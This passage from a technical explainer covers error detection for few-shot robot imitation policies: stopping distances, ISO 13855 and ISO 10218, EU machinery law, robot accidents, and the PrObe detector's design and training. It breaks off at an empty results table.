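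In a factory, the damage can spread to other machines. In Yeh and colleagues' task, the robot waits for a box, puts a product into it and moves the box to the next conveyor belt. If the product lands beside the box and the robot carries on, an empty box travels down the line. The cause may well persist, as new lighting would, and then the next box is likely to leave empty too. If the robot handles one box every 30 seconds and a person checks once an hour, up to 120 faulty boxes could go out before anyone notices.

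A robot that halted after the first mistake would leave one product on the table and make the problem obvious. Halting has drawbacks, particularly if the robot is pouring something, but it keeps one error from causing the next.

### How far the arm moves before it stops

An alarm takes time to arrive, and the arm keeps moving until the brakes have done their work. If a detector needs $n$ frames at $f$ frames per second, the arm moves at speed $v$, the controller takes $t_r$ seconds to react to the alarm and the brakes slow the arm at a rate $a$, the total distance is

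$$d = v\,\frac{n}{f} + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

PrObe, the detector that Yeh and colleagues propose, reacted within five frames in one failed attempt they examined. The table uses five frames at 10 frames per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s². The frame rate, speeds and braking figures are illustrative, and a real robot's manufacturer would have to measure them.

| Arm speed | Distance before the alarm | Distance while stopping | Total |
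|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 12.5 cm | 4.1 cm | 16.6 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 25 cm | 11.3 cm | 36.3 cm |
| 1 m/s | 50 cm | 35 cm | 85 cm |

At all three speeds, the arm travels farther before the alarm than it does while stopping. Better brakes would therefore help less than a faster detector or a slower arm. Slowing the arm also reduces its kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, so the arm carries sixteen times as much at 1 m/s as at 0.25 m/s.

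Some accidents happen too quickly for an alarm to help. A mug that slips off a 75 cm table reaches the floor in $\sqrt{2 \times 0.75 / 9.81} \approx 0.39$ seconds, or about four frames. Yeh and colleagues describe a simulated attempt that ended because the mug had left the table. Their detector, PrObe, had only six frames to respond, and its score had just begun to rise at the last one. To save the mug, a detector would have to recognise the poor grip before the fall.

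Safety engineers do a similar calculation when they decide how far a person must be kept from a machine. The international standard ISO 13855 covers the placing of safeguards such as light curtains, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z.$$

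Here $S$ is the separation distance in millimetres, with a minimum of 100, and $T$ is the response time of the whole system in seconds. $K$ is the person's approach speed, which is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for someone walking. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with the lower speed, as long as the result is at least 500 mm. $D_{DS}$ allows for a person reaching over, through or under the light curtain's field, and $Z$ is any further allowance the application needs.

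The arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.6 seconds to stop after a signal. If we set the last two terms to zero for simplicity, a light curtain that responds in 0.05 seconds gives $T = 0.65$ and a separation of 1,040 mm. A signal from the learned detector would take half a second to arrive, raising $T$ to 1.1 seconds and the separation to 1,760 mm. For the arm at 0.25 m/s, the two separations are 500 mm and 1,160 mm. In both cases the slower signal adds about 70 cm, which is a lot of floor space in a kitchen.

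Even this comparison favours the detector. The formula counts time from the person's arrival, which a light curtain is built to detect. An error detector responds only to mistakes in the task, so it may give no warning when someone walks up to a robot that is performing its task correctly.

The formula also measures distance from a hazard zone, which can cover everywhere that an arm bolted to the floor can reach. A home robot that drives around has no such fixed zone. If its arm and a person move straight towards each other at the speeds above, the gap closes by about 2.6 metres in the time it takes to detect an error and stop. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the new edition adds a dynamic calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. The standard does not cover ejected material or objects that fall under gravity, so the spilled water and the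 falling mug require other safeguards.

### Safety functions with a rating

The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and the workpiece. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a technical article by the safety engineer Matthias Umbreit, Part 2 lists an installation's safety functions and gives each a default reliability.

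Engineers express that reliability as a performance level, from a to e, or as a safety integrity level (SIL). Performance level d corresponds to one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours of operation. Level d or SIL 2 is the default for a protective stop, in which a device such as a light curtain halts the hazardous motion, and for the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. The emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, has a lower default of level c or SIL 1. A designer may depart from these defaults only after a more thorough risk assessment.

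The 2025 edition also includes the earlier rules for robots that share a workspace with people. Methods include monitoring the distance to the person and letting a person guide the robot by hand. Power and force limiting has grown most in importance. With this method, the robot usually works without a fence and may touch people, but only below set limits. The limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part in place or pushes it aside. They cover both force and pressure, since a sharp edge can injure at a force that would be harmless on a padded surface. A push of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 cm² of padding, but 500 newtons per square centimetre on an edge of 0.1 cm².

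In a factory, an engineer assesses the installation with a known tool and workpiece. The pressure limits are harder to apply to a few-shot robot because its owner can give it new objects after the sale, and a gripper that is safe holding a mug may not be safe holding a bread knife.

The standard has lighter rules for very weak robots, which it calls Class I. Taczała, an industrial-robot manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 mm/s. These robots usually need only performance level b. The arm that pressed on a hand with 250 newtons would be at five times the force limit, although its speed was within the limit.

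ISO 10218 does not cover the owner's kitchen. Part 1 excludes service robots and consumer products for household use, and Part 2 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access. The standard for robots that work around the public is ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, including mobile servants like the one in the kitchen example. Research has been slow to take up such standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer addressed standards.

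### Why a learned detector has no such rating

A rating of level d requires evidence that dangerous failures are extremely rare, and testing alone can hardly provide it. If failures arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $H$ hours is $e^{-\lambda H}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million hours, an engineer would need

$$e^{-\lambda H} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{3.0}{10^{-6}} \approx 3 \text{ million hours}$$

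without a single failure, which is about 340 years of continuous running. Manufacturers of conventional safety systems get round this by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and by adding second channels and self-checks.

That calculation does not apply to a neural network. The network may miss an error even when its hardware works perfectly, because the kitchen looks different from the training rooms. The miss rate then depends on the kitchen, and nobody has measured it there.

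Published results are also far outside the required range. The *OGAM* monitor missed nine failures in 130 attempts by OpenVLA, which is about four an hour if each attempt took a minute. Most missed errors would hurt nobody, but even if only one in a thousand were dangerous, there would be about four dangerous misses every thousand hours, some four thousand times the upper limit for level d.

A detector may also fail at the same time as the policy it monitors. A smear on a shared camera lens affects both, as does a shared task embedding that doesn't distinguish the two bowls. A protective stop with its own sensor and circuit can still work when the policy is completely wrong.

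Rated functions can also miss errors, because they respond to people, forces and speeds and contain no information about the task. The next table compares the two kinds of protection.

| Event | Force limits and protective stops | Learned error detector |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks into the arm's path during correct work | Stop the arm or limit the force of contact | Has no error to detect |
| The gripper presses a hand against the table | Limit the force | May react, but probably after contact |
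| The mug goes into the wrong bowl | Do nothing | This is its main purpose |
| A glass tips and spills | Do nothing, since the forces are small | May react if the spill is visible |
| An empty box moves to the next conveyor | Do nothing | May react while the box is still in view |
| The computer that runs the policy and the detector crashes | Still work if they are on separate hardware | Raises no alarm |

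A sensible design therefore uses both safety-rated functions and an error detector. The rated functions protect people even if the detector never works, and the detector reduces spills, breakages and faulty products. The detector can also protect people indirectly, for instance by flagging a weak grip on a pan of hot oil, but the safety case should not depend on it.

The new ISO 10218 also has a safety function that suits a detector's alarm fairly well. Besides the emergency stop, IBF Solutions describes a "normal stop" that should halt the machine without accidentally releasing its load. It is meant for routine use, such as stopping at the end of a shift, but a robot that has just picked up the wrong glass also needs to stop without dropping it.

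### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers consumer as well as professional machines, so it includes the kitchen robot that ISO 10218 leaves out. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Older summaries give 14 January because the text was later corrected. The European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a robot that complies with the standard is now presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Directive, which will apply for only about three more months.

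Manufacturers may assess many machines themselves, but the Regulation requires an outside assessor for six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the final act. Two of the six cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, either as a separate component or built into a machine.

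It is unclear whether an error detector belongs in those categories. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or it might also cover the far more common systems that learn in the factory and then stay fixed. A detector for few-shot policies is even harder to classify, because its weights can stay fixed while what it treats as an error changes with every new set of demonstrations.

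Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety component could fall under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves most of the AI Act's technical requirements for such machines into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write these requirements as amendments that apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, the duties remain, but their practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A company may therefore start selling home robots in 2027 before the detailed AI requirements exist, although the general health and safety requirements will apply in full.

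The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and whether a detector meets it depends partly on how the manufacturer describes the detector. A component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for user assistance, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety do not count. A company could present its detector as a convenience that tells the owner when a mug is in the wrong bowl. If the company promised that the same software would stop the robot before it broke something or hurt someone, it would be describing a safety function.

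Calling the detector a convenience may not keep it outside the definition, which also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. If the company removed a fence or raised the arm's speed because it trusted the detector, a missed error would create that danger.

### Recorded accidents

Robots do kill people at work, though rarely. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched federal records of workplace deaths and in 2023 reported 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. In roughly four out of five, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance. Most of the robots were fixed installations, and the figures provide little evidence about the dangers of home robots or learned policies.

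More recent cases involve humanoid robots in public. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site, reports that a humanoid accidentally kicked a child during a martial-arts show in China and that the episode ended well. *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλωτσάει κατά λάθος μικρό παιδί (βίντεο)*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews on what appears to be the same video, adds that the kick hit the child in the stomach and knocked the child down, with dozens of other small children close by. Viewers asked why the organisers had let children stand so near.

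An error detector might not have prevented the kick. If the robot was performing its routine as planned, the kick would have matched any demonstration of the routine, and the mistake was that a child stood within reach. More distance, or a protective stop triggered by the child's approach, would have addressed the problem directly.

News reports of equipment damage are just as hard to connect to a particular kind of policy. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and erupted in sparks. A detector could in principle have detected the robot leaving its course. But at an illustrative running speed of 3 m/s, a robot would travel 1.5 metres during a half-second delay before it began to brake.

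None of these accidents has been traced to a few-shot imitation policy, but this is weak evidence of safety because such policies have had little opportunity to hurt anyone. Yeh and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, and they note that the risk to nearby people and objects often restricts real-world experiments to simple tasks. News outlets also favour spectacular accidents over smaller losses, such as a chipped glass or a box shipped empty, which are the ones an error detector is most likely to prevent.

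## Training a detector for places it has never seen

Yeh and colleagues point out that having a person watch the robot and stop it when it goes wrong is costly and sometimes impossible. They propose training a model to do this instead, a problem they call adaptable error detection (AED). The detector has to learn about errors in the company's rooms and then work in a kitchen with only the owner's five demonstrations to go on.

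At every step, the detector receives the rollout so far together with the demonstrations, and judges whether the latest frame is normal or an error:

$$\hat{y}_t = \phi(h_t, \mathcal{D}) = P\left(c_t = \text{error} \mid \text{enc}(h_t, \mathcal{D})\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the detector, $c_t$ is the true status of the latest frame, and enc is an image encoder, either the detector's own or the policy's.

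All of these inputs come from a camera that records colour and depth. The detector gets no reward signal, no force readings and, once deployed, no labels marking which earlier frames were errors. The features it reads from the policy's encoder summarise the images differently but add no new measurements. If the gripper holds the mug too weakly, the detector cannot detect the weak grip until the mug visibly moves.

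*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026), a small simulated study, suggests that cameras alone can detect many failures. It collected attempts that a two-armed robot had wrongly logged as successes. A detector using the final camera image caught 99% of these failures when the robot was handing over a cube and 94% when it was inserting a peg. A detector using joint speeds caught 97% and 65%, respectively, and those figures are optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise. Both detectors judged finished attempts, so the study doesn't show how early a camera could detect a failure.

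### Three difficulties

The first difficulty is that an unfamiliar room can cause false alarms. Many anomaly detectors learn what normal examples look like and flag anything far from them. In a new kitchen, the walls, the table and the mug all differ from the training images, so such a detector may flag a robot that is behaving correctly. *EqC* (2026) makes the same objection to novelty detectors, which can prompt a person to take over from a robot that was working well. AED instead supplies examples of both success and failure from many rooms, so that the detector can learn differences between success and failure that do not depend on the room.

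Errors may also happen without a sudden visible change. When the robot leaves a drawer slightly open or carries the mug towards the wrong bowl, the frame in which the error begins looks much like the one before it.

Finally, the detector has to detect errors before the attempt ends. Yeh and colleagues rule out existing few-shot methods for finding anomalies in video because those methods use statistics from the whole recording.

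### Making failures on purpose

The training protocol relies on the company's control over its base environments. For each one, the company has a few demonstrations and an optimal policy, meaning a controller that already solves the task there. In a simulator, this could be a script that uses the exact position of every object. The protocol has three phases:

1. The company trains the few-shot policy on the optimal policy's successful rollouts and the demonstrations.
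2. It trains the detector on successful rollouts, failed rollouts and demonstrations. If the detector reads the policy's encoder, the encoder's weights stay fixed.
3. The policy attempts the task in a novel environment while the detector monitors it. The company collects no practice rollouts there.

Yeh and colleagues produce the failed rollouts by running the optimal policy and disturbing it at a critical moment, such as when the gripper is about to close on an object. They know when they intervened, so they can label every frame as normal or error.

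Failures that a policy produces by itself rarely come with such labels. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes 8,000 simulated attempts in which every failure ran to the 300-step limit, so the time an attempt ended does not show when it went wrong. Recordings of real robots may also contain little of the error. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an operator stopped failing attempts early, and only 9 to 14% of the frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began.

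The error may not happen at the same time as the disturbance. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026), which also tests detection by injecting disturbances, cautions that an injected change need not produce a harmful action. A nudge might leave the gripper well placed to grasp the mug, and the error might appear several frames later.

In each training step, most of the detectors receive five demonstrations, ten successful rollouts and ten failed ones, all from the same base environment. Half of the training rollouts are failures, whereas a deployed policy may fail one time in ten. That difference is reason enough not to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that something has gone wrong.

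### Adding hesitation and jerks

The few-shot policy moves a little differently from the optimal policy it learned from. It may pause above the mug or approach it in small jerks and still succeed. A detector trained only on the optimal policy's successes could raise many false alarms by flagging these movements as errors.

Yeh and colleagues reduce this problem with rollout augmentation. They randomly apply one of four operations to each frame and its label in a recorded rollout.

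| Operation | Probability | Movement it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the frame | 0.3 | The original movement |
| Drop the frame | 0.3 | Moving faster |
| Swap the frame with another | 0.2 | Moving unevenly |
| Copy the frame | 0.2 | Slowing down or pausing |

If copying adds one duplicate, each original frame becomes on average

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.9$$

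frames. A rollout of 100 frames shrinks to about 90, so its overall pace hardly changes, but the movement within it becomes much less regular. Every frame of a successful rollout is still labelled normal, which teaches the detector that irregular movement alone is not an error.

In a test on the mug-and-bowl task, augmentation helped the detectors that use the history of the attempt. The benefit was greatest with SCAN, the policy that succeeded most often on that task and so gave the detectors the most chances to raise false alarms. A detector that looks at single frames from successful rollouts gained little or did worse, because dropping frames left it fewer distinct images to learn from.

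Augmentation changes the timing of a rollout but creates no new images, so it cannot add examples of an arm reaching for the mug from an unfamiliar side or of a missed grasp followed by a successful second try.

### Do manufactured errors resemble real ones?

The successful rollouts in AED are unlikely to include recoveries from mistakes, because the optimal policy that produces them has little reason to recover from anything. A policy that can recover will therefore look different from anything in the training data. *Foresight* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a toy lion and then a banana. After missing the lion, one policy may fail, while another picks up the banana and returns for the lion. A detector trained only on rollouts like the first policy's may classify the recovery as a failure.

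A detector may also learn to recognise the disturbance instead of its consequences. Bedi chose not to edit labels to create failures, because a detector trained on such failures would learn the rule behind the edits. AED avoids the crudest form of this problem, since the disturbance changes what the robot does. But if the disturbances always come at the grasp and push the arm in a similar way, the detector could still learn to look for that push, which a policy that drifts gradually towards the wrong bowl would not produce.

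*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compared manufactured failures directly with a robot policy's own, and the result is fairly encouraging. The researchers manufactured failures by altering successful simulated attempts so that, for example, the gripper stayed open or narrowly missed the object. They then ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks and classified three of its failures per task by hand. The mix of failure types was similar in both sets. This evidence is limited because they had chosen the types partly from an analysis of how policies fail, and two failures of the same type can still look quite different on camera.

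They also tested how well training on manufactured failures prepares a detector for real robots. Their detector is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It judges both written plans and completed steps. The table gives its accuracy after training on different data. The last three columns give accuracy on benchmarks recorded with real robots, and one of these benchmarks also includes a human arm.

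| Training data | New simulated tasks | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure data | 65% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated failures | 82% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Failures made from real recordings | 65% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures alone helped greatly in simulation, but on the real benchmarks it made little difference or lowered accuracy. The failures made from real recordings were also manufactured, often by changing the written instruction so that it no longer matched what the robot did. Neither kind worked well alone, but together they improved accuracy on all three real benchmarks, so manufactured failures can evidently be useful on real robots if they are varied enough. The AED detectors train only on simulated images, and these results give reason to doubt that they would work equally well in a real kitchen.

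Another approach starts from real failures. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the robot's movement from a recorded failure, places it in the scene of a successful attempt and uses a video model to generate the result. Of the 75 generated clips selected for training, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. A detector trained on these clips and 66 real recordings caught 33 of 36 failure events, up from 28 with the real recordings alone, and gave false alarms in none of the 41 error-free attempts, down from five. The test recordings came from a separate session of the same industrial task, so they do not show whether the detector would work somewhere new.

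The company could also run its own few-shot policy in the base environments and collect the failures. *AHA* (2024), which describes a detector trained on procedurally altered simulations, suggests sampling failures from trained policies to get a more open-ended range of them. Someone would then have to find the first bad frame in each recording, which isn't necessary when the failures come from deliberate disturbances.

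### Seven tasks in 475 environments

Yeh and colleagues built their benchmark in the robot simulator CoppeliaSim, with several light sources, soft shadows and textured objects. The benchmark contains 322 base and 153 novel environments.

| Task | Base environments | Novel environments | Wrong target available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 18 | 18 | Yes |
| Press a button | 27 | 18 | No |
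| Put a mug in a bowl | 90 | 42 | Yes |
| Move a glass of water | 42 | 20 | Yes |
| Tidy an object under a shelf | 49 | 25 | Yes |
| Box a cube and shelve the box | 60 | 18 | No |
| Pack a product in a factory | 36 | 12 | No |

With 20 attempts per novel environment, each of the three few-shot policies (NaiveDC, DCT and SCAN) produces 3,060 rollouts. The last column of the table shows whether the scene contains a second drawer, bowl, coaster or shelf that the robot could mistake for the right one. Three tasks have only one possible target, which makes it easier for a detector to do without the demonstrations.

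In the drawer task, the robot must fully close the same drawer as the demonstrator without moving the other one. It can fail by leaving the drawer partly open, closing the wrong drawer or closing both at once.

The robot can fail at each of the shelf task's three stages. It may fail to pick up the object, lose it on the way or leave it sticking out from under the target shelf. The last error can appear so late that the detector has only a few frames to raise an alarm.

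The benchmark tests detectors in new places but not on new tasks. Yeh and colleagues train and test the detectors separately for each task and leave a single detector for many tasks to future work. The novel environments also come from the same simulator as the base environments, so the two probably differ less than a company's training room and a real kitchen.

### Four detectors that use only images

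Yeh and colleagues compared their own method, PrObe, with four detectors they adapted from earlier work. Each of the four has its own image encoder instead of using the policy's, so the company can train it once and use it with any policy.

| Detector | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SVDDED | The current frame and an average of all demonstration frames | The history of the attempt, the order of the demonstration and any training on failures |
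| TaskEmbED | The current frame and the first and last demonstration frames | The history of the attempt and the middle of the demonstration |
| LSTMED | All frames of the attempt so far | The demonstrations |
| DCTED | All frames of the attempt so far and the demonstrations | The policy's knowledge of the task |

SVDDED is the detector whose misleading AUPRC served as an example in the first section. If $g$ is its encoder and the demonstrations contain $M$ frames $d_1, \dots, d_M$, its score is in essence

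$$s_t = \left\| g(o_t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g(d_j) \right\|.$$

The average mixes the reach, the grasp and the placement, so it may not resemble any of them. A correct first frame can be far from the average, while placing a mug in the wrong bowl may barely change the distance.

TaskEmbED learns from failures as well as successes, but it too scores one frame at a time. An open gripper just above the mug on the table is normal before the grasp but an error after a missed grasp. If the images from these two moments are identical, TaskEmbED gives them the same score.

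LSTMED can distinguish these situations because its recurrent network carries information forward from earlier frames. But it has no information about what the owner demonstrated, so it cannot distinguish the wrong bowl from the right one. Yeh and colleagues expect it to perform best when errors occur at about the same time as they did in training.

DCTED has both the history and the demonstrations, so in principle it can detect any error visible in the images. But it must learn to interpret those images from the base environments alone, without the task knowledge that the policy gained by learning to act. Its separate encoder can be an advantage when the policy's task embedding has confused the two bowls.

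### Scoring without frame labels

Yeh and colleagues have no frame labels in the novel environments, so they use the whole-rollout rule described in the first section. They apply it at 5,000 evenly spaced thresholds to calculate AUROC and AUPRC.

This rule is adapted from *Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation* (Wong, Tung and colleagues, 2021), which tested a detector that could interrupt the robot during an attempt. An interruption changes the outcome, so Wong, Tung and colleagues repeated the same run in simulation without the detector and counted an alarm as correct if that run failed. AED's main experiment does not need the repeat because its detectors process recordings of attempts the policies have already finished.

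Besides giving full credit to alarms raised before anything has gone wrong in a failed attempt, the rule can reward a detector that ignores what the robot does. Suppose a policy succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts in one kitchen and 7 of 20 in another, and the detector raises an alarm at the first frame in the second kitchen and never in the first. Over all 40 attempts, it gets 13 of the 14 failures right and raises 7 false alarms in 26 successes. Its AUROC is

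$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{13}{14} + \frac{19}{26}\right) \approx 0.83,$$

although it has only learned to recognise a difficult kitchen. Differences this large do occur in the benchmark, as SCAN's uneven results on the factory task showed. There is no evidence that any of the AED detectors works this way, but the scores cannot rule it out. Researchers could check by calculating the AUROC separately for each environment.

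The rule can also penalise a correct alarm. If the detector raises an alarm when the robot misses the mug, but the robot then succeeds on its second try, the rule counts the alarm as false even though the missed grasp departed from the demonstrations.

Frame labels allow stricter scoring. Santhosh and colleagues count a failure as detected only if an alarm falls within the labelled interval. This measure still needs to be reported with a false alarm rate, because their untrained model detected 25 of 36 failures but also raised alarms in all 41 error-free attempts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* also reports the delay between the start of a failure and its detection. One monitor caught 99% of failures with a median delay of 10 steps, and another caught 95% with a median delay of 25 steps.

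AED could use such measures without giving the detector extra information, because the benchmark's organisers can label the novel environments and use the labels only for scoring. Yeh and colleagues did this by hand for a small set of SCAN's attempts at the mug-and-bowl task.

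## PrObe: finding errors in the policy's own features

The four image-only detectors have to learn from scratch what matters in a task, although the policy has already learned much of it. For the policy to carry a mug to a bowl, its internal vectors must contain some information about where the mug is, whether the gripper holds it and which bowl the demonstrations call for. PrObe, short for Pattern Observer, takes these vectors, called policy features, as input instead of camera images. In their conference slides, Yeh and colleagues motivate PrObe by asking whether the policy "knows" that it is deviating from the demonstrations, meaning whether the features change in a recognisable way when an attempt goes wrong, and whether the change looks the same in a kitchen as in the training rooms.

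Yeh and colleagues expect a further benefit from keeping the policy's weights fixed, because the encoder PrObe relies on in the kitchen is the same one it trained with. But each trained PrObe works with only one policy. The 17th number in DCT's features is unrelated to the 17th number in SCAN's, so a company that replaces its policy must train a new PrObe.

### One frame, step by step

When the camera records frame $t$, the policy's encoder turns it into a vector $f_t$ of 256 numbers, and the task-embedding network supplies a vector $z_t$ representing the demonstrations. The policy uses both to choose its next action, so PrObe can reuse them without extra computation.

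PrObe begins by dividing the features by their length:

$$u_t = \frac{f_t}{\lVert f_t \rVert_2}.$$

With three numbers instead of 256, the features might be $(3, -4, 12)$. Dividing them by their length, $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 144} = 13$, gives about $(0.23, -0.31, 0.92)$. If a brighter lamp doubled all three numbers, the result would stay the same. This step is meant to reduce the influence of an unfamiliar room, but it removes only changes that scale every number equally. A new tablecloth that changes the numbers by different factors still alters $u_t$.

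A learned gate then gives each number an importance between 0 and 1:

$$g_t = \sigma(W u_t + b).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are weights that PrObe learns in the base environments, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Ideally, the gate gives high importance to features that separate normal frames from errors and low importance to features that respond to the wallpaper. Suppose the gate assigns $(0.9, 0.1, 0.2)$ in the example.

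PrObe multiplies these importances by the signs of the features, which gives $(0.9, -0.1, 0.2)$. The third feature, originally by far the largest, now counts for less than a quarter as much as the first. A feature's size affects the result only through the gate. Its sign is the same in a bright kitchen and a dim one, unless the change in light pushes its value across zero.

Instance normalisation, which shifts and rescales a set of values so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation 1, completes this part of the calculation. Applied across the three numbers, it gives about $(1.35, -1.03, -0.32)$. Yeh and colleagues call the result the pattern features,

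$$p_t = \text{IN}\left(\text{sign}(u_t) \odot g_t\right),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. Their slides present this whole stage, the pattern extractor, as the answer to the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar room.

The pattern features of successive frames go into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates its memory with every frame. Its output $q_t$ is the pattern flow, a running summary of how the features have changed since the attempt began. The LSTM needs only the frames that have arrived so far, so PrObe can detect errors during the attempt. Yeh and colleagues preferred it to the newer transformer because rollouts arrive one frame at a time and neighbouring frames hold crucial information when an error begins.

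So far nothing in the calculation involves the demonstrations. PrObe brings them in by normalising the task embedding, passing it through a learned linear layer and applying the tanh function:

$$z'_t = \tanh\left(A\,\text{IN}(z_t) + c\right).$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, like an LSTM's output. PrObe joins $z'_t$ to the pattern flow and computes the probability $\hat{y}_t$ that the frame is an error. The slides link this comparison to the difficulty of detecting errors without a visible change, such as a mug moving smoothly towards the wrong bowl.

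Joining the movement and task-embedding vectors does not compare them, so the output layers have to learn from failures in the base environments which combinations signal an error. Whether PrObe can detect that the arm is reaching for the wrong bowl also depends on where the mistake arises. If the task embedding represents the left bowl and the arm heads right, there is an inconsistency for PrObe to detect, but not if the embedding itself has confused the bowls.

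PrObe has about 0.65 million trainable weights, compared with 11 to 14 million for the other detectors, because it reuses the policy's encoder. The LSTM probably accounts for most of PrObe's weights, since an LSTM with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has about 526,000.

### Three training losses

PrObe's training combines three losses in a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda_{\text{cls}} L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{pat}} L_{\text{pat}} + \lambda_{\text{tem}} L_{\text{tem}}.$$

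The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is binary cross-entropy, averaged over all frames. For a frame with label $y$, which is 1 for an error and 0 for normal, it equals

$$-\left[y \ln \hat{y} + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat{y})\right].$$

If a frame is an error, the loss is 0.11 when PrObe gives it an error probability of 0.9 and 2.3 when PrObe gives it 0.1. Computing this loss requires the frame-by-frame labels that the deliberate disturbances provide.

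The sparsity loss $L_{\text{pat}}$ is the average absolute value of the pattern features (an L1 loss). It is meant to leave most of the numbers near zero so that a change in the rest stands out. Because of normalisation, the network can't lower this loss by shrinking all the numbers, only by concentrating the pattern in a few of them. Suppose normalisation acts on the 256 numbers of a single frame. If half of them are 1 and half are −1, the average absolute value is 1. If one number is 15.97 and all the others are −0.063, the mean and standard deviation are still 0 and 1, but the average absolute value is only 0.12.

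Yeh and colleagues considered forcing the features into discrete codes, which would also make changes easy to notice. They decided against it because the code size needed might vary from task to task.

The temporal loss $L_{\text{tem}}$ trains PrObe to keep normal and error frames apart in the last vector before the output. Training picks an anchor frame from a failed rollout, a positive frame with the same label and a negative frame with the opposite label. If $e_a$, $e_p$ and $e_n$ are their vectors, the loss averages

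$$\max\left(\lVert e_a - e_p\rVert_2 - \lVert e_a - e_n\rVert_2 + m_t,\ 0\right)$$

over many such triplets. It is zero once the negative frame lies farther from the anchor than the positive frame does, by at least the margin $m_t$.

In a standard triplet loss the margin is a constant $m$. PrObe adjusts it for time:

$$m_t = m\left(1 - \alpha(d_{ap} - d_{an})\right),$$

where $d_{ap}$ and $d_{an}$ are the distances in time from the anchor to the positive and negative frames, each capped at a maximum. Take $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ as an illustration. With a positive frame 2 steps away and a negative frame 5 steps away, the margin is $1 - 0.1 \times (2 - 5) = 1.3$. With the distances reversed, it is 0.7.

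If the negative frame's vector is 1.0 farther from the anchor than the positive frame's, a margin of 1.3 gives a loss of 0.3, so training widens the gap. With a margin of 0.7, the loss is zero and training leaves the gap unchanged. The margin is adjusted because two error frames can look very different if they are far apart in time. A gripper that has just missed the mug and an empty gripper opening over the bowl ten seconds later both show an error, but pulling their vectors close together would erase the difference between two stages of the task.

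The adjustment may make the temporal loss require the least separation at the start of an error, where separation matters most for a prompt alarm. When the anchor comes just after the error begins and the negative frame just before, $d_{an}$ is small, so the margin shrinks. The classification loss still penalises every mislabelled frame on either side of this boundary.

### Twenty-one comparisons

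In the main experiment, Yeh and colleagues ran all five detectors on recorded rollouts of three policies on each of seven tasks. PrObe has the best AUROC in 15 of the 21 task-policy pairs and the best AUPRC in 17. By AUROC, it never ranks below third and its average rank is 1.4. LSTMED, the detector that receives the history of the attempt but no demonstrations, has the next best average rank, 2.9.

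The table lists five pairs in which PrObe leads on both measures, then five in which it trails on at least one. Random alarms would have an AUPRC equal to the failure rate.

| Task and policy | Failure rate | AUROC: PrObe | AUROC: best other | AUPRC: PrObe | AUPRC: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
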